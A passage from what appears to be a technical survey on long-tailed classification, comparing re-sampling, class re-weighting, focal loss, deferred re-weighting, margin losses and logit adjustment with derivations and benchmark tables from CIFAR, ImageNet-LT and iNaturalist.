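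Over-sampling avoids these jolts but can cause over-fitting, because the network sees the same 50 photographs repeatedly. It does undo minority collapse, but collapse is seldom the main problem at an imbalance ratio of 100. Under-sampling discards images that would have helped the network learn good features. On CIFAR-10 with step imbalance, Cao and colleagues found that re-sampling over-fitted the rare classes and re-weighting under-fitted them.

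Both methods can still help a great deal. Cao and colleagues removed 90% of the negative reviews from a collection of film reviews and trained a recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative.

| Training | Error on positive reviews (frequent) | Error on negative reviews (rare) | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 2.9% | 70.8% | 36.8% |
| Re-sampling | 7.1% | 45.9% | 26.5% |
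| Inverse-frequency weights | 5.2% | 42.1% | 23.7% |

Weighting cut the error on the rare class by 29 points and raised it on the frequent class by only two, but the rare class's error was still eight times as high.

The gains shrink when there are fewer rare examples. Mustapha and colleagues over-sampled the rare class in each of their two-class datasets. The networks recognised more rare examples, but mostly at the expense of the frequent class, and they still missed many on the most imbalanced datasets. *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) covers a harder case, with photographs of plants, insects and animals in which one of two classes makes up 5% or 1% of the images. At 1%, under-sampling left between 188 and 249 training images from 80 to 125 species, or two or three per species. Accuracy was 51% to 59% with under-sampling and 50% to 58% with over-sampling, when guessing would give 50%. Weighted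 cross-entropy did better than either.

Weights also change the meaning of the network's probabilities. Suppose that the true probabilities of the classes for some image are $q_1, q_2, \dots$. Weighted cross-entropy is then lowest when the network predicts

$$p_c = \frac{w_c\,q_c}{\sum_j w_j\,q_j}.$$

*Misaligned by Design* (2025) points out that the more heavily a class is weighted, the further its predicted probability moves from the true one. With a weight of 99 on a rare class and 1 on a frequent one, an image with a 5% chance of belonging to the rare class gets a predicted probability of 84%. The weights are meant to cause this shift when the test set is balanced, but a doctor who read the output as the chance of a rare disease would greatly overestimate it.

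### The effective number of samples

Weighting classes by inverse frequency implies that 5,000 images are 100 times as informative as 50. Cui and colleagues argue that the ratio is smaller, because the more images a class has, the more likely a new image is to resemble an existing one.

Their argument treats each image as a small region of volume 1 inside a space of volume $N$, which holds everything that the class can look like. A new image either falls entirely inside the region that earlier images already cover, adding nothing, or entirely outside it, adding 1. Let $E_{n-1}$ be the expected volume that the first $n-1$ images cover. The next image falls inside it with probability $E_{n-1}/N$, so

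$$E_n = \frac{E_{n-1}}{N}\,E_{n-1} + \left(1-\frac{E_{n-1}}{N}\right)(E_{n-1}+1) = 1 + \beta E_{n-1},\qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The first image covers a volume of 1, the second brings the total to $1+\beta$, the third to $1+\beta+\beta^2$, and so on. The sum of this series is the effective number of samples:

$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}.$$

The $j$-th image therefore adds $\beta^{j-1}$, and the total $E_n$ never exceeds $N = 1/(1-\beta)$. Cui and colleagues weight each class by $1/E_n$ instead of $1/n$. They can't measure $N$ for each class, so they choose one $\beta$ for the whole dataset by trial and error. The table shows what each value implies for the largest and smallest classes at an imbalance ratio of 100.

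| $\beta$ | $N$ | $E_n$ for 5,000 images | $E_n$ for 50 images | Weight ratio, CIFAR-10-LT (5,000 and 50 images) | Weight ratio, CIFAR-100-LT (500 and 5 images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 39.5 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 993 | 48.8 | 20 | 79 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 3,935 | 49.9 | 79 | 98 |

At $\beta = 0.9999$ the weights are close to inverse-frequency weights, and at $\beta = 0.9$ they almost vanish on CIFAR-10-LT.

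Cui and colleagues tested these four values of $\beta$ with five loss functions. On CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100, the best combination used $\beta = 0.9999$ and lowered the test error from 29.64% to 25.43%. On CIFAR-100-LT, the best of the 20 combinations used $\beta = 0.9$ and lowered the error only from 61.68% to 60.40%. Yuan's repeated runs on CIFAR-100-LT had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points, so the best of 20 equally good settings could look 0.7 points better than average by luck alone.

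On CIFAR-100-LT, the near-inverse-frequency weights lowered the error slightly at a ratio of 10 but raised it at every higher ratio, by far the most at 100 and 200:

| Imbalance ratio | Images in the rarest class | Test error, no weights | Test error, $\beta = 0.9999$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | about 50 | 44.29% | 42.88% |
| 20 | 25 | 48.86% | 50.70% |
| 50 | 10 | 56.15% | 57.54% |
| 100 | 5 | 61.68% | 66.01% |
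| 200 | 2 or 3 | 65.16% | 74.53% |

Cui and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how much variety each class contains. CIFAR-100 has narrower classes than CIFAR-10, so each has fewer distinct prototypes, and $N$ and $\beta$ should be smaller.

How varied the classes are doesn't seem to fully explain when the weights help. In the same paper's experiment with the 20 broad superclasses of CIFAR-100 as labels, the weights with $\beta = 0.9999$ raised the error from 51.60% to 60.51% at an imbalance ratio of 100, even though a class like "large carnivores" is surely as varied as a CIFAR-10 class. The size of the rarest class can't be the whole explanation either, because on CIFAR-10 the same $\beta$ still helped at a ratio of 200, with 25 images in the rarest class. The number of small classes may matter too. The covering argument gives the shape of the weights but doesn't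 predict how strong they should be.

Re-weighting fails more severely under step imbalance. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, effective-number weights raised the error from 61.5% to 78.7% when half of the CIFAR-100 classes had five images each.

### Focal loss

Focal loss weights images by how well the network already classifies them, and ignores class size. If $p$ is the probability of the labelled class, the loss is

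$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p ,$$

where $\gamma$ controls the strength of the effect. With $\gamma = 2$, an image at $p = 0.9$ keeps 1% of its ordinary loss and one at $p = 0.1$ keeps 81%. Since rare images tend to have low $p$, the hope is that focal loss will favour them without needing to know the class sizes.

Focal loss by itself barely changed the error on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100. Cui and colleagues tried three values of $\gamma$. The best gave an error of 29.62%, against 29.64% for plain cross-entropy, and the other two gave slightly higher errors. On CIFAR-100-LT, the best error with focal loss was 61.31%, against 61.68% for cross-entropy.

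A rough calculation suggests why. Early in training, when the network predicts little more than the class frequencies, $p$ is about 0.4 for images of the largest class and 0.004 for those of the smallest. With $\gamma = 1$, the factors are 0.6 and almost 1, so each image of the smallest class gets about 1.7 times the weight of one from the largest, which has 100 times as many images. Later, the network fits nearly all its training images, including the rare ones, so their factor shrinks too. Focal loss also raises the weight of hard images in frequent classes, and there can be many of these.

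Focal loss helped when combined with class weights. With weights set by $\beta = 0.9999$, the error on CIFAR-10-LT was 27.63% with cross-entropy and 25.43% with focal loss. Some of this difference may come from the change in outputs, because the focal loss of Cui and colleagues gives each class its own yes-or-no output instead of a share of one softmax. They also warn that putting extra weight on hard examples puts extra weight on mislabelled ones.

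### Why weights wear off

Class weights may stop mattering if training goes on long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained for 1,000 epochs without regularisation (penalties or constraints that discourage over-fitting). The weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs early in training, but had almost no effect by the end.

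Networks trained with different class weights gave the same answer on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on 78%. Changing the class weights 256-fold made no more difference than changing the random seed. This comparison slightly understates the effect of weighting, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine seeds for each weighting before computing the 82%. They saw the same pattern when they trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, but only after more than 100 epochs, and researchers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

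The explanation lies in how cross-entropy behaves once a network classifies every training image correctly. The network can then lower its loss simply by scaling up its logits. Let $m_i$ be the margin of image $i$ before scaling and $s$ the scale. With two classes and a large $s$, the weighted loss on the image is approximately

$$w_i\,e^{-s m_i} = e^{-(s m_i - \ln w_i)} .$$

A weight of 100 is the same as subtracting $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ from the scaled margin, which is the margin times $s$. A rare image with this weight has the same loss as a frequent image with weight 1 when its margin is larger by $4.6/s$. This difference is 0.92 at $s = 5$ but only 0.09 at $s = 50$. As $s$ grows, the images with the smallest margins dominate the loss whatever their weights, and the network settles on the boundary that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. That boundary depends on where the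 training images lie, so neither re-weighting them nor adding exact copies changes it.

In the simplified problem that Lyu and colleagues solved, the maximum-margin boundary lies too close to the rare class, and re-weighting cannot move it. Byrd and Lipton saw this in practice when they subsampled either cats or dogs and reduced the weight of the other class by the same factor. The network still assigned too many test images to the larger class, so they suggest under-sampling as an alternative to re-weighting when the dataset is large enough.

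Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that when a linear boundary can separate the classes, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent approaches the same maximum-margin direction for any bounded set of weights. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. The weights still affect the bound during training, and it is lowest when the images nearest the boundary have the largest weights. When no linear boundary separates the classes, the weights change where the classifier ends up, however long training lasts.

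Most networks aren't trained for 1,000 epochs without regularisation, and regularisation brings some of the effect back. An L2 penalty, which discourages large values in the network's weights, stops $s$ from growing, so $4.6/s$ stays large enough to matter. Byrd and Lipton found that this penalty restored part of the influence of class weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training without limiting the size of its weights, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some influence, for reasons that Byrd and Lipton couldn't explain.

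They see this as a separate problem. If the effect of a class weight depends on the L2 penalty, a weight of 100 has no fixed effect, and there is no principled way to choose the penalty that gives the intended correction. In Cui and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, the weights still made a clear difference after 200 epochs, improving results on one dataset and worsening them on the other.

The best weight also depends on the size of the model. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses the retraining of a network's last layer on two classes. If the layer has few parameters relative to the data, there is a weight that equalises the errors on the two classes, but it differs from the weight that would be best with unlimited data. Beyond a certain level of over-parameterisation, no weight equalises the errors, and it is best to make the rare class's weight as large as possible.

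### What weights do early in training

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the early phase of training, when weights do matter. They trained a small convolutional network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With plain cross-entropy, the network could tell the two frequent digits apart by step 40, frequent digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70.

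One explanation of the order in which a model learns to tell classes apart uses a model like the layer-peeled one, in which the feature vector of every image can take any value, and replaces cross-entropy with squared error to make the analysis tractable. The time this model needs to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the strength of the corresponding pattern in the labels. If frequent classes have $R$ times as many images as rare ones, the pattern that separates two frequent classes is $\sqrt R$ times as strong as the one that separates two rare classes, so the model learns it $\sqrt R$ times sooner.

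Weights proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_c}$ cancel this difference exactly. By the same formula, full inverse-frequency weights overshoot, and the model learns to separate the rare classes $\sqrt R$ times sooner than the frequent ones. This may partly explain why practitioners have often found inverse-square-root weights more robust. At the end of training, the model reaches the same solution with or without weights, in line with Byrd and Lipton.

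### Deferred re-weighting

If weights help to place the boundary but interfere with learning good features, a researcher can apply them late in training. Cao and colleagues train with equal weights until the last reduction of the learning rate, then switch to inverse-frequency weights. On CIFAR, that means 160 epochs of the first and 40 of the second. The learning rate is small in the second stage, so the network changes little.

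Cao and colleagues based the schedule on a comparison of the features that networks had learned before the learning rate was lowered. They trained a new linear classifier on each network's features, using a large balanced dataset. The features from plain training worked better than those from re-weighting or re-sampling.

The table gives test errors, mostly at an imbalance ratio of 100. iNaturalist 2018 contains 437,513 photographs of 8,142 species, with naturally unequal numbers of photographs per species.

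| Dataset | Plain training | Effective-number weights throughout | Deferred inverse-frequency weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, exponential | 29.64% | 27.63% | 24.94% |
| CIFAR-10, step | 36.70% | 38.06% | 27.67% |
| CIFAR-100, exponential | 61.68% | 66.01% | 59.49% |
| CIFAR-100, step | 61.45% | 78.69% | 58.91% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 42.86% | 38.88% (with focal loss) | 36.27% |

Deferred weights did best in every row, and on CIFAR-100 they turned a loss of accuracy into a gain. The CIFAR runs in the last column also required a margin of the same size for every class, so the weights don't account for all of the gain there. The iNaturalist run used ordinary cross-entropy. *HAR* (Duggal, Freitas and colleagues, 2021) also reports a gain on ImageNet-LT, where deferred weights raised the accuracy of a 50-layer network from 44.9% to 48.5%. Adding focal loss to them lowered it slightly,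 to 47.9%.

Cao and colleagues say they cannot fully explain the gain theoretically. Byrd and Lipton's experiments suggest a possible explanation, which is that forty epochs at a low learning rate with weight decay are long enough for the decision boundary to shift but probably too short for the effect of the class weights to wear off.

### Weights that follow confidence or learning progress

Class weights are the same for every image in a class, and the weights above also do not depend on how training is going. Newer methods adjust the weights to the individual image or to the current state of the network.

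Duggal and colleagues attach extra classifiers at several depths of a network. An image adds to the loss at each classifier until one labels it correctly with enough confidence. A hard image can therefore contribute up to five losses and an easy one a single loss, whichever class they belong to. Combined with deferred weights and a margin loss, this method reached 51.0% accuracy on ImageNet-LT, 2.2 points more than the same combination without the extra classifiers.

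Wang and colleagues recompute the class weights for every batch. If $L_c$ is the average loss of class $c$ in the batch and $\bar L$ the average over classes, the weight is

$$w_c = \frac{\bar L\,L_c + \alpha}{L_c^2 + \alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ pulls the weight towards 1. Their aim is to give all classes the same average loss, but the formula equalises the losses after weighting. With $\alpha = 0$, a class with twice the average loss gets half the average weight, so a struggling rare class would count for less. A second factor works in its favour, which shrinks with the number of batches in which a class has appeared. With batches of 128 on CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100, the largest class appears in nearly all 84 batches of an epoch and the smallest in about five. The ratio of 17 between these counts is much milder than the ratio of 100 between class sizes.

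Wang and colleagues tuned the competing methods or used the settings that their inventors recommended, and averaged three seeds. These are accuracies on CIFAR-100-LT:

| Weights | Ratio 50 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.51% | 41.62% | 36.78% |
| Inverse square root of class size | 47.85% | 42.45% | 35.69% |
| Effective number | 48.11% | 43.34% | 39.05% |
| Focal loss | 48.71% | 42.13% | 38.22% |
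| Two-component weights | 50.19% | 45.35% | 40.57% |
| Wang and colleagues | 52.59% | 47.88% | 43.14% |

The proposed method beat the best competitor by about 2.5 points at each imbalance ratio. Focal loss did better here than in the earlier experiments, gaining 3.2 points at a ratio of 50 but only half a point at 100.

Shinde and colleagues add a penalty for every class to the cross-entropy loss. The penalty grows with how often the network predicts the class, and it grows faster for classes with large logits and low entropy, which the network has presumably learned well. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, their headline accuracy of 49.79% is the best of several runs. Their average over five runs is 48.88%, which is 8.5 points above their own plain baseline but about the same as the strongest competing loss in their comparison (48.83%). The 48.83% figure seems to come from an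 earlier paper.

The method also includes a term that seems to work against its stated purpose, which is to support a rare class when the network predicts it less often than in the previous epoch. As printed, the term adds 1 inside a square that training then minimises, which pushes the predictions for that class down further. Removing the term nevertheless lowered accuracy by four points. When Shinde and colleagues varied its strength, accuracy was 45.8% at 0.5, 49.8% at 1, 46.5% at 2 and 47.6% at 5. This uneven pattern suggests that some of the four-point difference is due to chance.

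The weight that Jagati, Tembhurne and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long-Tailed Learning*, propose depends on both the confidence $p$ in the labelled class and the share $f$ of the training set that the class makes up:

$$(e - f')^{\,0.75-p},\qquad f' = f \text{ if } p<0.75, \text{ otherwise } 1-f .$$

On CIFAR-100-LT, the class part has little effect on the weight. For an image at $p = 0.1$, the weight is 1.89 in the largest class and 1.92 in the smallest, because even the largest class has only 4.6% of the images. The method is therefore closer to a mild focal loss than to a class weight. At an imbalance ratio of 100, it raised accuracy from 38.43% to 39.86% over plain cross-entropy, and from 45.00% to 48.91% when added to Balanced Softmax, a loss that shifts the logits by class frequency. The results aren't fully consistent. Accuracy on ImageNet-LT with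 the same settings is 45.62% in one table and 44.12% in another, and one variant scores higher on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 200 than at 100.

Comparing such gains across papers is risky because the baselines differ. For plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100, Jagati and colleagues list 38.4%, Yuan measured 39.7%, Shinde and colleagues 40.4% and Wang and colleagues 41.6%. This three-point spread is larger than the gain reported for many of the weighting methods.

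## How do margin losses and logit adjustment help rare classes?

Margin losses and logit adjustment change the class scores so that more of the close decisions go to rare classes. Plain training leaves the decision boundary too near the rare classes, and both methods move it away from them. On four large image datasets, a widely used version of logit adjustment raised accuracy on rare classes by 2 to 21 points and lowered it on frequent classes by 2 to 6. The arguments for the two methods differ on how far the boundary should move.

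### Larger margins for rarer classes

In the bound that Cao and colleagues proved, the main term for a class with $n$ training examples and margin $\gamma$ is proportional to $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. A larger margin can therefore make up for having few examples. With two classes, changing the bias term of the last layer moves the boundary towards one class and away from the other. One margin grows by as much as the other shrinks, so the best boundary minimises

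$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}\qquad\text{with }\gamma_1+\gamma_2\text{ fixed}.$$

Moving a little margin from class 1 to class 2 raises the first term at the rate $1/(\gamma_1^2\sqrt{n_1})$ and lowers the second at the rate $1/(\gamma_2^2\sqrt{n_2})$. At the minimum the two rates are equal, which gives

$$\frac{\gamma_1}{\gamma_2}=\left(\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)^{1/4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma_j\propto n_j^{-1/4}.$$

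With 50 examples in one class and 5,000 in the other, the rare class gets a margin $100^{1/4}\approx3.16$ times as large, or 76% of the two margins' sum. This makes the expression above 21% lower than it would be with equal margins. Cao and colleagues add that if the error of large networks falls like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, the exponent becomes $-1/3$ and the rare class's margin should be 4.6 times as large.

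Their loss builds this margin into cross-entropy. If $z$ are the logits and $y$ is the labelled class, the loss is

$$\ln\Bigl(1+e^{\Delta_y}\sum_{k\neq y}e^{z_k-z_y}\Bigr),\qquad \Delta_y=\frac{C}{n_y^{1/4}},$$

where $C$ is a constant that the researcher tunes. During training, the correct logit needs an extra lead of $\Delta_y$ to reach the same loss as under ordinary cross-entropy. Predictions on new images use the plain logits. Cao and colleagues also rescale every feature vector and every class's weight vector to length 1, which stops the network from meeting the margin simply by scaling up its logits. The derivation covers two classes that the network separates perfectly, and they extend the rule to many classes without a proof.

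The table shows their test errors at an imbalance ratio of 100. The last two columns differ only in whether the margin depends on class size, so comparing them is the most direct test of the $n^{-1/4}$ rule.

| Dataset | Plain training | Class-size margins | Equal margins, deferred weights | Class-size margins, deferred weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, exponential | 29.64% | 26.65% | 24.94% | 22.97% |
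| CIFAR-10, step | 36.70% | 33.42% | 27.67% | 23.08% |
| CIFAR-100, exponential | 61.68% | 60.40% | 59.49% | 57.96% |
| CIFAR-100, step | 61.45% | 60.42% | 58.91% | 54.64% |

Margins based on class size beat equal margins by 1.5 to 2 points on the exponential schedule and by more than 4 points on the step schedule. Without deferred weights, the margin loss gained only 1 to 3 points over plain training. On film reviews with 90% of the negative ones removed, the margin loss with deferred weights had an error of 30.8% on negative reviews, compared with 42.1% for inverse-frequency weights. The error on positive reviews was about the same for both.

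### Correcting the scores for class frequency

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, start from Bayes' rule instead of an error bound. Let $\pi_y$ be the share of class $y$ in the training data. The probability of the class given an image $x$ is then

$$P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)\propto P(x\mid y)\,\pi_y .$$

On a balanced test set every class is equally common, so the factor $\pi_y$ drops out:

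$$P_{\text{bal}}(y\mid x)\propto P(x\mid y)\propto\frac{P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_y}.$$

A network trained with cross-entropy estimates $P_{\text{train}}$, with probabilities proportional to $e^{f_y}$, where $f_y$ is the logit. Dividing these probabilities by $\pi_y$, the class's share of the training set, is the same as subtracting $\ln\pi_y$ from the logit, so the best prediction on the balanced test set is the class with the highest $f_y-\ln\pi_y$. This raises the logit of a class with 50 training images by $\ln 100\approx4.6$ relative to that of a class with 5,000.

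Suppose a network trained on CIFAR-10-LT sees a photograph and finds only two classes plausible, airplane (the largest class) and truck (the smallest).

| | Airplane | Truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Probability | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| Logarithm of the class's share | −0.91 | −5.51 |
| Adjusted logit | 3.91 | 6.01 |
| Adjusted probability | 10.9% | 89.1% |

The correction changes the prediction from airplane to truck. The odds favoured an airplane by 100 to 1 before the network processed the image and by only 12 to 1 afterwards, so the image was evidence for a truck. With these two classes, the correction flips every airplane prediction made with a probability below 99%.

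This correction works on a network that has already finished training, and researchers had used it for two-class problems long before 2020. Menon and colleagues also put it inside the loss, as

$$-\log\frac{\pi_y\,e^{f_y}}{\sum_j\pi_j\,e^{f_j}} .$$

Training fits the sum $f_y+\ln\pi_y$ to the skewed data, so $f_y$ alone is the balanced score. The researcher adds $\ln\pi_y$ during training and predicts with $f_y$. Subtracting $\ln\pi_y$ at test time as well would correct for the imbalance twice.

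Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) independently derived the same loss in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* and named it Balanced Softmax. They multiply each exponential by the class size $n_j$ instead of the share $\pi_j$. The loss is the same because $\pi_j$ is $n_j$ divided by the dataset size, which cancels between numerator and denominator.

Like the loss of Cao and colleagues, the logit-adjusted loss requires a larger lead for rare classes, but the size of that lead depends on both classes being compared. A truck image needs an extra lead of 4.6 over airplane and none over another class with 50 images. In Cao and colleagues' loss, a class's $n^{-1/4}$ margin is the same against every other class, including equally rare ones.

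The shift inside the loss also removes much of the early drop in rare-class accuracy. If all the $f_y$ start near zero, the shifted softmax already predicts the class frequencies, so the upward and downward pushes on the smallest class's logit cancel from the first update. Under plain cross-entropy, the downward push is about 27 times as strong as the upward one. The rare class's own updates are still small.

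A shift is less likely than a class weight to cause large, unstable updates. When the network already classifies a rare image well, a shift of 4.6 multiplies the loss by about 100, just as a weight of 100 would. When the network gets a rare image badly wrong, the weight still multiplies the gradient by 100, but the shift barely changes it.

### The two methods on the same benchmarks

Menon and colleagues compared the methods at an imbalance ratio of 100 on CIFAR and on two larger datasets. These are test errors, with results for the margin loss and deferred weights added from Cao and colleagues:

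| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 27.16% | 61.64% | 53.11% | 38.66% |
| Margin loss | 26.65% | 60.40% | 52.15% | 35.42% |
| Margin loss, deferred weights | 22.97% | 57.96% | not reported | 32.00% |
| Logit adjustment after training | 22.60% | 58.24% | 49.66% | 33.98% |
| Logit adjustment in the loss | 22.33% | 56.11% | 48.89% | 33.64% |

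Logit adjustment beat the margin loss alone on all four datasets. With deferred weights, the margin loss came close to logit adjustment on CIFAR and beat it on iNaturalist. But Menon and colleagues took the margin loss's error rates on CIFAR and iNaturalist from Cao and colleagues, whose plain baselines were worse than theirs by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 points on iNaturalist. Relative to their own baselines, the margin loss gained 7.4 points on iNaturalist and logit adjustment gained 5.0.

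Adding the $n^{-1/4}$ margin to the frequency shift lowered the error to 31.56% on iNaturalist but raised it to 51.25% on ImageNet-LT.

Ren and colleagues ran the losses themselves, which makes their comparison fairer. They also tested a version of Balanced Softmax with $n_j^{1/4}$ in place of $n_j$, which they derived from the margin bound. It shifts the logits by 1.15 between classes of 50 and 5,000 images, a quarter of what Bayes' rule requires. These are their accuracies:

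| Loss | CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 100 | CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 200 | CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 100 | CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 77.4% | 71.2% | 45.3% | 41.0% |
| Margin loss of Cao and colleagues | 78.9% | 73.6% | 46.1% | 41.3% |
| Balanced Softmax with $n^{1/4}$ | 78.4% | 71.6% | 46.4% | 41.9% |
| Balanced Softmax | 83.1% | 79.0% | 50.3% | 45.9% |

The full shift gained about five points over cross-entropy at an imbalance ratio of 100, while the two losses based on the bound gained about one point. Ren and colleagues suggest that the bound is too loose to set the size of the correction.

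Menon and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, the classifier that minimises their loss has the lowest possible balanced error. The margin loss lacks this guarantee when the classes overlap. They tested both losses on 10,000 artificial examples in two overlapping clouds of points, one of which held 5% of the examples. Their loss came close to the best possible balanced error, and the margin loss did not.

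### Multiplying the logits instead of shifting them

Additive shifts can lose their effect, as class weights can, because a fixed shift such as 4.6 produces a smaller margin relative to the logits as the network scales them up.

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proved this for linear classifiers that can separate two classes. As the classifier's weights grow, it approaches the ordinary maximum-margin boundary whatever the shifts and class weights. Factors that multiply the logits keep their effect, because scaling up all the logits leaves the ratio between the factors unchanged. Their vector-scaling loss combines all three kinds of correction:

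$$-\omega_y\log\frac{e^{\Delta_y f_y+\iota_y}}{\sum_c e^{\Delta_c f_c+\iota_c}} .$$

Here $\omega_y$ is a class weight, $\iota_y$ is a shift and $\Delta_y$ is a factor (not the margin in Cao and colleagues' loss). In the limit, the rare class's margin is $\Delta_{\text{frequent}}/\Delta_{\text{rare}}$ times the frequent class's, so the rare class needs the smaller factor to get the larger margin. One of the paper's settings is $\Delta_y=(n_y/n_{\max})^{0.15}$, which gives a class with a hundredth as many images as the largest class a factor of about 0.5, and therefore about twice the margin.

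The small factor hurts the rare class at the start of training because it also scales down the gradient. When all the logits are zero, a factor of 0.5 has the same effect as a class weight of 0.5. Kini and colleagues therefore add shifts to offset the early harm. On CIFAR-10-LT, a network with factors alone reached about 93% training accuracy after 200 epochs, and one with both reached about 97%. After 300 epochs, the two networks had almost the same balanced accuracy, as the theory predicts.

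The final accuracies support the theory less clearly:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, exponential | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, exponential | CIFAR-100, step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 71.94% | 62.69% | 38.82% | 39.49% |
| Shifts only | 80.81% | 78.23% | 42.87% | 45.69% |
| Factors only | 79.55% | 73.26% | 42.57% | 44.12% |
| Both | 80.82% | 79.10% | 43.52% | 46.53% |

Shifts alone beat factors alone in every column, although the theorem implies that shifts stop mattering. The theorem covers linear classifiers in the limit of very long training, and training for 200 epochs with a penalty on large weights probably stops well short of that limit. Using both added at most 0.9 points. That figure is optimistic because Kini and colleagues chose the settings on the test set, and the combined loss includes the other two as special cases.

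### Why finite data break the derivation

The Bayes argument assumes that the network's probabilities are right for the training distribution, which they seldom are with only a handful of images per class. A network that has fitted its 50 truck photographs may give a new truck far too low a logit, and the size of that error doesn't depend on $\ln\pi_y$. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the derivation also assumes $P(x\mid y)$ is the same in training and testing, but a few images of a rare class are a poor guide to what its test images look like. A shift also adds the same number to a class's logit for every image, so it can't repair features that don't distinguish the class from others.

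To allow for a model's poor probability estimates, Menon and colleagues subtract $\tau\ln\pi_y$ from each class's logit, where $\pi_y$ is the class's training frequency and $\tau$ is a coefficient the researcher tunes. On CIFAR-10-LT, the best $\tau$ lowered the error of the after-training correction from 22.60% to 19.08%. On the other three datasets, tuning lowered the error by less than 0.4 points. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the training frequencies with the class frequencies implied by the trained model's own predictions. Adding this to existing methods raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points on ImageNet-LT and by 0.4 to 1.7 on iNaturalist.

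In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) multiply each exponential in the loss by $n_j^\beta$ and tune $\beta$. They acknowledge that this is the loss of Menon and colleagues with $\tau=\beta$, but add an argument for why $\beta$ might differ from 1.

Zhu and colleagues take one network trained on balanced data and one trained on imbalanced data, and average the probability each gives to a class over the same imbalanced training set. On CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100, the balanced network's average for the four rarest classes is about six times their real share, because it gives them a little probability on each of the many images from frequent classes. The imbalanced network's average is about 20% below the real share. Zhu and colleagues use the ratio of the two averages as the correction and approximate it by $n^\beta$.

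This is a reason to tune $\beta$, but it doesn't explain the values they chose. If both networks were perfect, the two averages would be equal and $\beta$ would be 0, whereas Bayes' rule gives 1. A rough fit to their averages for CIFAR-10-LT gives about 0.7, but they searched only from 1.0 upwards. On Places-LT they chose 1.3, the value with the highest test accuracy.

With the chosen values, overall accuracy rose from 79.0% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100, and from 45.6% to 46.0% on CIFAR-100-LT, which is within the variation between runs. The gain on ImageNet-LT was 0.5 points. Zhu and colleagues report this gain as statistically significant, but the means and standard deviations in their table imply a p-value of about 0.3.

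### When the test set is not balanced

The correction also depends on knowing the test frequencies. If the share of class $y$ in the test data is $\pi'_y$, the adjusted logit becomes $f_y-\ln\pi_y+\ln\pi'_y$. In the example above, if airplanes are ten times as common as trucks at test time, the shift in favour of truck is $\ln 100-\ln 10\approx2.3$. This is less than the airplane's lead of 2.5, so the prediction stays "airplane". *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes an earlier method, LADE, that uses the test frequencies in this way.

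Theory for test data with the training frequencies reverses the margin rule. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Scales*, bound the ordinary error rate, in which every test example counts equally. For two separable classes with features of similar size, the part of their bound that depends on the margins is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1}{\gamma_1^2}+\frac{n_2}{\gamma_2^2}} ,$$

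and minimising it with $\gamma_1+\gamma_2$ fixed gives $\gamma_j\propto n_j^{1/3}$. With 50 and 5,000 examples, the frequent class should now have the larger margin, by a factor of 4.6. Cortes and colleagues describe this as a contradiction of the $n^{-1/4}$ rule but trace it to the difference in goals. When 99% of the test examples belong to one class, protecting that class lowers the total error most.

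Their multi-class loss divides the difference between each pair of logits by a margin for the labelled class. They choose these margins by cross-validation, so their experiments don't test the $n^{1/3}$ rule directly. They gave the test sets the same imbalance as the training sets, and trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 100:

| Loss | Accuracy on the imbalanced test set |
| --- | --- |
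| Cross-entropy | 70.05% |
| Balanced Softmax | 65.36% |
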